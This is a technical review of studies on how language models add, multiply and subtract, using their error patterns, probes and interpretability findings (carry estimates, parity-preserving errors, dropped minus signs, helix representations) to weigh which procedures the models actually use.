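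The digits that models write after a mistake also fit lookahead poorly. For 246 + 155 = 401, a wrong guess about the carry into the hundreds would give 301. Baeumel and colleagues report that models that began with 3 wrote 391 instead. A column algorithm that lost the carry from the units would produce 391, and so would a model that estimated a total of about 390 and worked out the final 1 separately.

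When adding 256 and 142, which makes 398, models that wrongly began with 4 continued to 400. In column addition, a wrong carry into the hundreds only would give 498, and a wrong carry from the units would give 408. Baeumel and colleagues think that after a wrong digit, the model generates remaining digits that keep the answer close to the correct total. They base this on examples and give no count of how often it happened.

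### Errors near whole-number carry potentials

*The Shape of Addition* tested the noisy estimate on harder problems, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The researchers started Qwen3-4B's reply with each problem and an equals sign, so the model had to answer immediately, with no hidden steps.

Its errors were most common where the carry potential was close to 1 or 2, and rarest about halfway between whole numbers. With $\sigma$ at about 0.05, the noise formula had an $R^2$ of 0.80, so it accounted for 80% of the variation in error rates. The researchers fitted it only to digits that were wrong by one. These made up 93% of the errors at the answer's fifth digit, the one they studied most closely. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B showed similar patterns, with an $R^2$ of about 0.7.

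The formula still seems to leave many errors unexplained. With $\sigma$ at 0.05, the carry would be wrong for about 4% of digits, so a model that made no other mistakes would get about two-thirds of these sums entirely right. Qwen3-4B got 28% right. The noise may be greater at some positions than others, or the model may also make errors unrelated to the threshold.

One-digit lookahead would also produce errors when the carry potential is near a whole number. With three numbers, it has to guess the carry when the next column sums to 8, 9, 18 or 19, and the potential is then usually close to 1 or 2. In random sums, it would get about 40% of digits wrong when the potential was within 0.1 of 1 or 2, at most about 10% when it was 0.1 to 0.2 away, and none when it was further away. It would get about 35% of the sums entirely right, which is closer to Qwen3-4B's result. *The Shape of Addition*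 doesn't fit lookahead to the same errors, so the $R^2$ of 0.80 doesn't show that noise explains them better.

The researchers also trained probes to read arithmetic quantities from the network's final layer. On a set in which half the answers were wrong, a probe recovered the exact raw column sum 89% of the time, compared with less than 4% for guessing. The network therefore usually had the right column sum even when it wrote the wrong digit, which suggests that the errors came from the carry.

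A second experiment supports this. The researchers recalculated each digit from a raw column sum and a carry. When both came from probes, 86.7% of the digits were right, about the same as the model's own 86.3%. Replacing only the probe's carry with the true one raised the figure to 96.0%, while replacing only the probe's raw column sum raised it to just 90.5%.

The column algorithm also uses raw column sums and carries, so these results partly support a model's explanation that it adds by columns. They don't support the order of steps in such an explanation. In probes trained on every layer, the raw column sum and the carry both became readable at about layer 24 of 36. If the network had added the columns first and then passed carries along from the right, you would expect the carry to become readable later than the sum. However, a probe can miss a value that the network stores in an unfamiliar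 form, so this is only weak evidence about the order.

The probes also don't establish that the network stores a continuous carry potential. A probe trained to read the carry as a whole number was right 96.8% of the time, while one trained to estimate the potential and then round it down was right 92.1% of the time. Because the second task is harder, its lower accuracy is at most weak evidence against a continuous quantity, but it doesn't support one either.

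The strongest evidence for a continuous quantity comes from steering, which means changing the network's activity. The researchers took digits whose raw column sum ended in 3, so that a carry of 1 gives the digit 4 and a carry of 2 gives 5. They calculated the average difference in activity between these two cases and added different amounts of it to individual examples.

| Carry potential | Correct digit | Digit the model wrote | Steering needed to change it |
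|---|---|---|---|
| 1.62 | 4 | 4 | about +0.5 |
| 1.96 | 4 | 5 | about −0.1 |
| 2.00 | 5 | 4 | about +0.3 |
| 2.36 | 5 | 5 | about −0.5 |

The two wrong digits, whose potentials were close to 2, changed more easily than the two correct ones, as you would expect if the model had a noisy estimate near the threshold. But the intervention was in the final layer, just before the network chose a token, and its direction also runs from the digit 4 towards the digit 5. If the model was undecided between 4 and 5 for any other reason, a small push in that direction would change its answer just as easily.

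### Several explanations for the same errors

Close carry errors dominate the mistakes of some models, but they distinguish only one of the proposed procedures from the rest. These are the shares of carry errors that would count as close carry errors when two long random numbers are added:

| Procedure | Close carry errors as a share of carry errors |
|---|---|
| Column algorithm that loses carries at random | 19% |
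| Column algorithm that misjudges totals of 9 and 10 | 100% |
| One-digit lookahead | 100% |
| Noisy estimate with $\sigma$ at 0.05 | about 98% |

The results on the five sets of three-digit sums show that Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B didn't rely on the next column alone. The results don't rule out a mixture in which a model sometimes uses only the next column and sometimes uses columns further along. They also can't distinguish a noisy estimate from a column algorithm that misjudges totals of 9 and 10, at least without separate results for each combination of tens and units digits.

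Each study sorts errors by a different quantity. Bie and colleagues use the next column's total including the carry, Baeumel and colleagues use its raw sum, and *The Shape of Addition* uses the carry potential. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to vary one of these quantities while holding another fixed. For example, 4520 + 3410 and 4580 + 3350 have the same hundreds total including the carry, but different raw sums. Bie and colleagues' 10,000 sums must contain thousands of such columns, so sorting their errors again might be enough.

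Some errors don't fit any of these procedures. *The Shape of Addition* prints one example, with longer numbers than in its main experiment:

651507672825 + 369229089834 + 294552136401 = 1315288899060

Qwen3-4B wrote 1315289000060, which is 101,000 too high. The first wrong digit is a 9 that should be an 8, and three zeros follow it, as if the model had rounded 288,899 up to 289,000. If it had only invented a carry, the digits after the 9 would have been right and the answer would have been a million too high.

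This resembles the answer of 400 to 256 + 142, and suggests that the model represented the total, at least roughly, as well as the separate columns. Alternatively, the model may have chosen digits that fitted what it had already written, without detecting anything wrong with the 9. The zeros might then be a repair, like a child's improvisation after getting stuck, and wouldn't show how the model produced the 9.

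### Lining up the columns

The column algorithm begins by lining up the digits of the two numbers, a step people hardly think about. A model that describes the algorithm will usually include this step, but misalignment errors suggest that the model sometimes gets it wrong. For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. In Bie and colleagues' test, the two numbers always had the same length, so a person who wrote one under the other would notice a misalignment at once.

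When the models shifted a number, they usually shifted it by one token. That was one place for models that read single digits and three places for Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o.

GPT-5 was also more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, so that its last token was full. The misalignment rates of GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 followed the same three-digit cycle. Models with single-digit tokens didn't show this cycle, but they misaligned numbers more often overall. Longer tokens may therefore help a model align digits, except when a token is only partly filled.

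All the models except GPT-5 nearly always treated the first number as the longer one. Bie and colleagues suggest this is because people usually write the longer number first. If so, these models were following a pattern in their training text instead of lining up the units digits, as the column algorithm requires.

Suppose a model answers 5679006 and then explains that it lined up the digits, added each column and carried. Its claim to have lined up the digits is false for this answer, but the rest of the explanation could be true, because adding and carrying correctly with the wrong digits paired gives exactly 5679006. The answer is also evidence against a method based on a rough total, because it is more than eight times too large.

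Even when a model lines up the digits correctly, it may not do so as a separate step before adding. A person lines up the numbers once, so a misplaced number affects every digit of the answer in the same way. A model that writes one token at a time may have to find the matching digits again for each token. Bie and colleagues compared only the first six digits because models tend to make further errors as they continue, which would make long matches rare. Those further errors are easier to explain if the model lines up the numbers again for each token. The last digits of these answers could be used to test this. If an answer begins like the shifted sum and ends like the correct one, the model can't have lined up the numbers once and then added them.

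## Do mistakes in multiplication and subtraction point to the same procedures?

When models add, their wrong digits are mostly off by one and mostly occur where a carry is hard to judge. If models used column procedures for all arithmetic, you would expect the same trouble with carries in multiplication and subtraction, and some errors specific to each operation.

### Slips in long multiplication

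To work out 47 × 36 by long multiplication, you multiply 47 by 6 to get 282 and by 3 to get 141. You shift the 141 one place to the left, because the 3 stands for 30, and add the two partial products, 282 and 1410, to get 1692. Someone who knows this method can still misremember a times-table fact, forget or miscount a carry, or put a partial product in the wrong place.

| Slip | Sum of partial products | Answer | Tens digit |
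|---|---|---|---|
| None | 282 + 1410 | 1692 | 9 |
| Takes 7 × 6 to be 48 | 288 + 1410 | 1698 | 9, correct |
| Takes 4 × 6 to be 28 | 322 + 1410 | 1732 | 3, still odd |
| Takes 7 × 3 to be 24 | 282 + 1440 | 1722 | 2, now even |
| Loses the 4 carried from 7 × 6 | 242 + 1410 | 1652 | 5, still odd |
| Carries 3 from 7 × 6 instead of 4 | 272 + 1410 | 1682 | 8, now even |
| Loses the 2 carried from 7 × 3 | 282 + 1210 | 1492 | 9, correct |
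| Forgets to shift the 141 | 282 + 141 | 423 | 2, now even |
| Shifts the 141 two places | 282 + 14100 | 14382 | 8, now even |

These slips have no particular tendency to keep an odd digit odd or an even digit even. Losing the carry from the units changes the tens digit by the size of that carry, so the digit stays odd or even only if the carry is even. Of the 81 pairs of digits from 1 to 9, 58 produce a carry when multiplied, and the carry is even for 26 of them, or 45%. Table errors are similar. Taking 4 × 6 to be 4 × 7 changes the tens digit by 4, which is even, but only four of the nine digits from 1 to 9 are even. A carry that is off by one always turns odd into even or even into odd.

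Models that write out long multiplication make some of these slips. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small models to write out multiplications of four-digit numbers and inspected their mistakes. In the addition steps, the models made the familiar mistake of confusing column totals of 9 and 10, for example giving 9872 + 86380 as 106252 instead of 96252. They also wrote wrong digits that followed no obvious rule.

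### Wrong digits that stay odd or even

Bolton and colleagues tested five small open models on multiplication without written steps. Each model got 16,991 problems, from single digits up to three digits by four, in the form "47 × 36 =", and could write at most ten tokens.

The noise formula from addition fitted errors in two-digit products worse than a flat line, with an $R^2$ of −1.74 for Qwen3.5-2B. Noise could still be the cause, because carries can be much larger in multiplication than in addition. In 99 × 99, for example, the tens column totals 170, so 17 is carried. If the noise grows with the carry, a formula with a single noise level will fit badly.

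The wrong digits are harder to explain by a noisy carry. Qwen3.5-2B got 3,542 tens digits wrong, and 92.7% of them had the same parity as the correct digit, so they can't be off by one. A noisier carry would produce more errors of two, but it would still produce at least as many errors of one.

To judge the 92.7%, you need to know how often random errors would keep the parity. If the correct digit is 9, four of the nine wrong digits (1, 3, 5 and 7) are odd, so the rate is 4/9, or 44.4%. But a model may favour certain digits, so Bolton and colleagues counted how often the model wrote each digit in each column. For every error, they used these counts to find the share of same-parity digits among the digits other than the correct one, then averaged over the column. This gave between 44.3% and 44.5% in every column except the units.

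The units column needs a different baseline because a product is odd only when both numbers are odd. Three-quarters of products therefore end in an even digit, and the model's answers also end in even digits more often than odd ones. Suppose a model writes each even digit 15% of the time and each odd digit 5%. When the correct digit is 2, the other even digits make up 60 of the remaining 85 percentage points, so 71% of random errors would still have the correct parity. Bolton and colleagues put the baseline for the units column at 79.1%. The observed rate was 89.8%, so the effect in that column is modest.

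It is also far from universal.

| Model | Wrong tens digits with the correct parity | Products correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |

Llama and Gemma are at the baseline. Bolton and colleagues suggest that these two models may be so inaccurate that they are nearly guessing. Low accuracy may be part of the reason, but Qwen3.5-2B got only 26.5% of products of two three-digit numbers right, and 91% of its wrong hundreds digits still had the correct parity. Tokenization doesn't explain the difference. Gemma receives numbers as single digits, as Qwen does, and putting spaces between the digits in Llama's prompts didn't produce the effect.

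Long multiplication with slips would keep the parity of the tens digit a little under half the time, so it doesn't explain Qwen3.5-2B's errors. Forgotten shifts must also be rare, because with a two-digit multiplier a forgotten shift makes the answer at least 47% too small, and this model's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average.

The parity of the product's tens digit depends on more than which digits of the problem are odd. The numbers 47 and 43 have the same pattern of even and odd digits, but 47 × 36 is 1692, with an odd tens digit, and 43 × 36 is 1548, with an even one. They differ because the carry from the units is 4 in the first case and 1 in the second. To get the parity right, the model must therefore use that carry or something equivalent to it.

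One equivalent is the remainder after dividing by 20. For 47 and 36 the remainders are 7 and 16. Their product is 112, which leaves a remainder of 12, so the answer must end in 12, 32, 52, 72 or 92. A model that combined this with a rough estimate might answer 1672 or 1712, much as a model can add by combining a rough total with an exact last digit. Bolton and colleagues propose more generally that the model represents numbers as repeating patterns and tracks parity better than the exact digit. They haven't yet looked inside the network to check.

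In the highest columns, the errors look more like those in addition. Off-by-one errors made up 64% of wrong digits in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands, though there is less evidence here because only the largest products have these columns. A misjudged carry would explain such errors, but so would a slightly wrong estimate of the whole product, since these are the leading digits.

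### Products that are partly right

Earlier models often got the outer digits of a product right and the middle digits wrong. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right, and that its wrong answers often had the correct first and last digits.

A model can get the first and last digits of a product without long multiplication. The last digit of 47 × 36 depends only on 7 × 6. The first digit must be 1, because the product of any number in the forties and any number in the thirties lies between 1200 and 1911. Dziri and colleagues calculated that knowing the first digits of the two numbers removes about 79% of the uncertainty about the first digit of the product.

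They also trained GPT-3 to write out long multiplication. When it multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, which were larger than those in its training, 82.3% of its correct final answers followed at least one mistake in the written steps. Someone who relied on the steps would rarely get the right answer after making a mistake in them.

The last digit isn't always easy for a model, however. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) describes two Llama 2 models that confidently gave the correct first digit of 592 × 392 = 232064 but failed on the last, which requires only 2 × 2. Anyone multiplying from right to left would find that 4 first.

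Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, trained two newer models on multiplication and measured accuracy at each digit position in the answer. Accuracy was above 95% at both ends and fell to about 10% in the middle of the longer answers. They conclude that models learn shortcuts that predict each output digit from a few input digits, instead of learning the algorithm. The pattern alone is weak evidence for this, because a person following the algorithm but making slips would also make the most errors in the middle, where the most partial products and carries are added.

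### What a network computes when it succeeds

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) looks inside small networks to find out why the middle digits of a product are so hard to learn. The networks were trained from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers, written with the units first. A network trained only on problems and answers learned the two lowest digits and the highest one almost at once, and later the hundreds, but never the four digits between the hundreds and the highest. It got about 81% of digits right but only about 1% of whole answers. A network with 12 layers instead of two did no better.

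They trained another network of the same size with the steps of long multiplication written out, then removed a few more tokens of the steps in each round until only the problem and the answer remained. This network got every test product right without writing any steps.

Bai and colleagues then examined how it did this. While reading the problem, its first layer combined pairs of digits and stored information about their products at different positions. When the network wrote the answer, its second layer retrieved the pairs needed for the current digit. A probe could also read a running total from the network's activity much more accurately than in the network that had failed. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at 0, the running total for column $k$ is

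$$T_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + \left\lfloor \frac{T_{k-1}}{10} \right\rfloor$$

with nothing carried into column 0, and the digit to write is the last digit of $T_k$. For 47 × 36, the units give 42. The tens give 4 × 6 + 7 × 3 + 4 = 49, and the hundreds give 4 × 3 + 4 = 16. You write 2, then 9, then 16.

This column procedure uses carries but, unlike the usual school layout, never forms the partial products 282 and 1410. The steps the network was trained to write did contain such partial products, so a network taught to write one procedure may use another. Errors could help distinguish the two. Losing the carry from the units gives 1652 in both procedures, but losing the 4 carried from the tens in the running total gives 1292, while losing the 2 carried from 7 × 3 in the school method gives 1492.

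To test their explanation of the failure, Bai and colleagues trained a network without written steps but also rewarded it for representing the running total, and its accuracy rose to 99%. They conclude that ordinary training fails because it doesn't lead the network to connect each middle digit with all the digits it depends on. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that these connections are distant only because the digits are arranged in a line. When the digit products are arranged in a grid, each step involves only neighbours, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. But language models read numbers in a line, so they still face the difficulty.

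In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) got a small network to learn the same task without written steps by putting a space between digits, which raised accuracy from 1% to 89% in the best run. When they replaced the network's activity just before a middle digit with activity from a problem with a different carry, the digit changed to match the new carry in up to 84% of cases. This shows that the network uses carries, and its remaining errors were almost always off by one, as you would expect from getting a carry wrong. Qwen3.5-2B's errors in the tens column are of a different kind.

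Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, found that GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon made no mistakes when multiplying numbers with up to 20 digits. The University of Chicago news article *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, about the study by Bai and colleagues, is therefore out of date in claiming that even state-of-the-art systems fail at four-digit multiplication. The models in *Sketchpad* could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem, so the result doesn't show what they can do in a single pass. It also provides no wrong products to analyse.

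### Missing minus signs

In subtraction, the most common error researchers have found is leaving out the minus sign when the digits are right. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues, 2025) tested eight pretrained models, which had been trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. Nearly all did well when the answer was positive, but most got almost everything wrong when it was negative, often because they gave the right number without its minus sign.

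The table shows the accuracy of four of the models on problems with negative answers, with and without five solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | Range of numbers | No examples | No examples, ignoring the sign | Five examples | Five examples, ignoring the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–999 | 3.7% | 95.6% | 19.0% | 99.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0–999 | 8.1% | 33.5% | 31.5% | 87.7% |
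| Llama-3-70B | 0–999 | 0.2% | 49.1% | 1.5% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0–9 | 4.4% | 36.9% | 4.9% | 96.4% |

The models made the same sign error when the problem was written as −b + a, so the order of the numbers isn't the cause. Linear probes on the final layer of three models predicted whether the answer should be negative with at least 99% accuracy, so the models had this information but didn't use it to write the sign.

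Instruction-tuned versions of the same models got between 88% and 100% of these problems right. Jobanputra and colleagues suspect this is because the additional training included more such problems. But they also let these versions write up to 500 tokens instead of 20, so writing out steps may have helped.

Small networks that write out their subtraction can fail differently. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) had networks first compare the two numbers and swap them if the second was larger. Most errors came from misjudging which number was larger, and the column steps that followed were correct.

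A dropped minus sign doesn't look like a fault in column subtraction. For example, 217 − 584 is −367. Someone who writes 217 on top and keeps borrowing, even with nothing left to borrow from, gets 633. A child with the Smaller-From-Larger bug, who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column, gets 373. Getting 367 requires finding the distance between the two numbers, for example by subtracting the whole smaller number from the larger one.

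### Do models have the Smaller-From-Larger bug?

No published study seems to have tested whether this bug, so common in children, appears in language models' own subtraction, but the results of Jobanputra and colleagues allow an indirect check. Llama-3.1-70B was nearly perfect at subtracting random numbers up to 999 when the answer was positive. The bug would give the right digits for only about 33% of such pairs, those in which every digit of the larger number is at least as big as the matching digit of the smaller one, so it can't be the model's usual method. Results for single digits can't distinguish the bug from a dropped sign, because both give 5 for 3 − 8.

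Llama-3-8B scored 33.5% on problems with negative answers, which happens to match the bug's rate. But the model was also poor at addition, and giving it five examples raised the score to 87.7%. To tell whether the bug caused its errors, you would have to check whether its wrong answers were ones like 373.

*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) used subtraction to test how well a model can imitate a faulty procedure. The model played a third grader with misconceptions about borrowing while teachers questioned it. When it broke character, about two-thirds of the lapses showed knowledge or methods that the child shouldn't have had. The researchers then put questions that had already caused a lapse to GPT-5.3-chat again. It lapsed in 62% of cases when it saw only the question and in 90% when its instructions included the earlier conversation. Because of this selection,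 the rates are higher than they would be for questions in general. The results also don't show which procedure a model uses when it tries to be right.

*Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (2026) has models diagnose a pupil from eight subtraction problems. Smaller-From-Larger reproduces all eight of the pupil's answers, including the correct answers to the two problems that need no borrowing. Three of the problems the pupil got wrong contain no zero, which rules out a fault that affects only borrowing across zeros. A set built this way could also test models' own subtraction, if they solved the problems without written steps and made enough mistakes.

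## Does a model use one procedure or several?

Models' wrong digits in addition often look like misjudged carries, but Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits in multiplication don't. A model might therefore use different procedures for different problems, or run several at once. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that models have no general procedure even for addition and instead match patterns from their training text.

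In one study, twelve leading models and many smaller ones added pairs of whole numbers below $2^{64}$, which has 20 digits. The twelve got between 73.8% and 99.8% of the sums right. The prompt told the models to think step by step, so their answers usually followed written steps and don't show what a model does in a single pass.

Yan and colleagues reason that a model with a general rule should never become more accurate as the numbers get longer. It should do equally well on A + B and B + A, and it should still be able to add when other symbols replace the digits. The models they tested met none of these three conditions.

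### Longer numbers

Many models became less accurate at four to six digits and then recovered at eight to ten. Yan and colleagues' figures for Qwen2.5-7B are less striking. Its accuracy was about 99% up to three digits, fell to 79% at nine, stayed there until 13, dropped to 52% at 19 and rose to 58% at 20. The rise at 20 digits may be an artefact of the test. Every 20-digit number below $2^{64}$ begins with 1, so the leading digits never produce a carry, though they often do at other lengths.

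Even a real recovery in accuracy wouldn't require a second procedure. Some number lengths fit a model's tokens better than others, and one procedure may work best on the lengths most common in training text.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, worked out how accuracy should fall if a model does use one procedure throughout. They suppose that small errors in a network's attention build up as the task gets longer, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total error passes a threshold. If the error has $q$ independent components, each following a normal curve whose spread grows in proportion to the length $c$, the chance of a correct answer is

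$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\,\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\ \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)$$

where $r$ measures the noise, $\gamma(x,y) = \int_0^y t^{x-1}e^{-t}\,dt$, and $\Gamma(x)$ is the same integral taken to infinity. When $q$ is 2, this reduces to $1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$. With $r$ at 0.0001, accuracy would be 98% for 50 digits, 63% for 100 and 22% for 200. If each digit instead had its own independent chance of error, a model that got 63% right at 100 digits would get about 80% right at 50 and 40% at 200.

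Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 followed the curve closely when they added numbers of equal length. Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't follow it at all. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that it may use different algorithms for different lengths. They then told the models, without using the word "addition", to split each number into a list of digits and combine the lists in a fixed way. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the curve too.

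This is indirect evidence that the model switches methods. Raju and Netrapalli infer the switch from accuracy alone, and their new prompt also made the model write out every intermediate result, which could have made its errors more regular. The same formula also fits accuracy at reversing lists and solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, so a good fit doesn't identify a procedure. All three models could write hidden steps, so any switch may have happened in those steps.

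### Reversing the numbers

In Yan and colleagues' second test, some small models got A + B right and B + A wrong in about a fifth of pairs. This doesn't by itself show that those models use several procedures, because a single procedure that makes random errors will also produce such pairs. If a model always uses the same procedure, gets 90% of sums right, and makes its errors independently, the chance that it gets A + B right and B + A wrong is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%.

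The same calculation comes close to the published results. The table shows how many of 50,000 pairs a model got right in one order and wrong in the other in at least five of ten runs. The software was set to choose the most probable token each time.

| Model | Accuracy | A + B right, B + A wrong | Expected from independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 33.0% | 23.8% | 22.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.3% | 26.6% | 24.6% |
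| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0% | 14.9% | 14.1% |

The comparison is rough, since the accuracies appear to come from runs with more randomness. The expected figures are also slightly too high, because they are calculated as if all sums were equally hard. A model that gets every short sum right and 80% of long ones may average 90%, but it would produce the mismatch in only 8% of pairs. Order may therefore have a small real effect. But Yan and colleagues' text suggests that they counted mismatches in both directions. If so, independent errors would produce twice as many mismatches as the table shows, and the models would be more consistent than chance.

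Some mismatches persisted when the software sampled tokens at random. Llama-3.3-70B got 1,771 pairs, or 3.5%, right in one order in all ten runs and wrong in the other. Yan and colleagues take such cases as evidence against random noise. But a network can make the same carry error every time it processes the same input, and 4520 + 3510 and 3510 + 4520 are different inputs. Repeating each problem ten times doesn't average out such an error.

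Mismatches between a model's answers to a + b and b + a can help show whether a bug causes its errors. A child who never carries gives the same wrong answer in either order, and so does anyone whose mistakes depend only on the column sums. If a model's errors differ between the two orders about as often as chance predicts, a stable bug in column addition can't be causing most of them.

### Replacing digits with symbols

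For the third test, Yan and colleagues replaced the digits with letters, so that 6 + 6 = 12 became e + e = da. The prompt gave a complete addition table for these letters, explained column addition and worked through two examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 7.5%. The paper's summary gives 7.5% as an upper limit for models in general, but its tables show 9.6% for GPT-4o, 16.1% for DeepSeek-V3 and 56.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could write hidden steps.

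With letters, the model has to translate as well as add. It has to find each pair of letters in an unfamiliar table, and often look up another pair to add the carry. If it gets each digit of a 12-digit sum right 80% of the time, it will get only 7% of whole answers right, even if it understands column addition perfectly.

Qwen2.5-7B's results in one version of this test look very much like that. The table compares them with the expected results of a procedure that has a 74.5% chance of getting each digit right, calculated for the middle length in each group.

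| Digits in each number | 1–3 | 4–6 | 7–9 | 10–12 | 13–16 | 18–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.4% | 24.3% | 9.4% | 3.7% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| 74.5% per digit | 55.5% | 22.9% | 9.5% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.4% |

The close match suggests a single procedure with a constant risk of error at each step. This is only modest evidence, because in another set of results the same model scored 29% on one to three digits and almost zero on four to six. Yan and colleagues note that accuracy falls more steadily with symbols than with digits, as you would expect from an algorithm.

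Their training experiments support their view better. Further training on ordinary sums raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on those sums to 97.2%, but the model then got no symbol sums right. Training on symbol sums raised its accuracy on them from 0.6% to 30.7%, but left it unable to solve ordinary ones. If both tasks relied on one abstract rule, you would expect some of the improvement to transfer. However, narrow training can also make a model ignore instructions it used to follow, which may partly explain the zero scores.

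Giving models the rules of column addition with worked examples often made them worse at ordinary sums. Another language model graded how well they handled carries, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.5% without the rules and an average of 45.0% over three prompts that included them. The effect varied by model and prompt. Llama-3.2-11B scored 17.4% without the rules and 9.0%, 19.7% and 14.0% with them. The drop for Qwen2.5-7B suggests that it doesn't normally write out sums the way the prompt prescribed. The drop doesn't show that the model normally uses pattern matching, a label that doesn't predict any particular wrong answers.

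### Many partial rules

Experiments on networks' internal activity give more specific answers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four open models, including Llama-3-8B, on problems such as 226 − 68. Each number in these problems is a single token, so the model produces the whole answer in one pass.

Nikankin and colleagues found that a few attention heads copy the two input numbers and the operation to the position of the equals sign. Individual neurons in the later layers then raise the probability of certain answers. One neuron is active in subtraction when the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range more likely. Others respond to a feature of just one of the two input numbers, such as whether it is even. Each neuron supports many answers, but when the correct answer is 158, that number gets support from more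 neurons than any other. They call this a "bag of heuristics".

About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to answer most problems correctly. Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of these neurons to a rule, but they had defined the kinds of rule themselves and accepted a neuron if it matched a rule on 60% of the relevant problems.

To test whether the rules matter, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on problems the rule applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. This fits a mechanism that adds up the contributions of many rules, because the remaining rules can often still produce the right answer. The same mechanism appeared early in the training of one model, Pythia-6.9B, with no sign that it had replaced a different procedure.

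Nikankin and colleagues found that the problems Llama-3-8B got wrong had, on average, more neurons whose rules applied than the problems it got right, but these neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. Under this mechanism, a wrong answer is more likely if it shares many properties with the right one. For 226 − 68, the model could answer 168, which, like the correct answer 158, is even, ends in 8 and lies between 150 and 180.

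### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe similar networks in terms of geometry. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In each network, the activity for a number $a$ closely followed a combination of a straight line and several circles:

$$\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right] \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

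A line and one circle together make a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the line combined with all the circles a generalised helix. Numbers with the same last digit share a position on the circle with period 10. The circle with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

You can add numbers on a circle by adding their angles. For 47 + 38, each unit on the period-10 circle is a turn of 36°. The 7 gives 252° and the 8 gives 288°, which add up to 540°, or one full turn and 180°, so the answer ends in 5. On the period-100 circle, each unit is 3.6°, so 47 gives 169.2° and 38 gives 136.8°, and the total of 306° corresponds to 85. The network does this on all the circles in the same pass, without carrying from the units to the tens.

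Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their helix formula by replacing a network's activity for a number with the values the formula predicts. The replacement preserved most of the information the network needed to answer correctly. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two numbers together, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for their sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't determine exactly how the network combines the two numbers' helices, but they suspect it uses identities such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$.

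The circles seem to protect against imprecision. The numbers also lie almost perfectly on a line in GPT-J's activity, but when Kantamneni and Tegmark added positions on that line, they got fewer than 20% of sums up to 100 right, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J.

This mechanism should produce errors that preserve the last digit, because the period-10 circle supports 75, 85 and 95 equally. GPT-J got 19.5% of the sums wrong. When its wrong answer was a number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%.

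Lost carries could also make answers 10 too low, but then every sum with this error should need a carry, compared with 45% of random pairs. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that sums with this error were not significantly more likely to need a carry than GPT-J's other errors. The several hundred errors of this kind were enough to reveal a difference that large. This is strong evidence against GPT-J adding two-digit numbers by columns and omitting the carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the errors arise when GPT-J turns the helix into an answer. The network is also slightly biased towards smaller numbers, which would explain why answers were more often too low than too high.

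### One addition module for several tasks

*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026), a summary by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an addition module in Llama-3.1-8B that works on remainders. For 6 + 8, the module computes the sum's remainders when divided by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4. Together with circles for larger periods, these remainders identify the sum as 14.

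The full study, *Arithmetic in the Wild* by Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), shows that the network also uses this module for months, weekdays and hours. When asked for the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The network also represents months on a circle of twelve, which would let it go directly from August to February, but it doesn't use that circle for the calculation.

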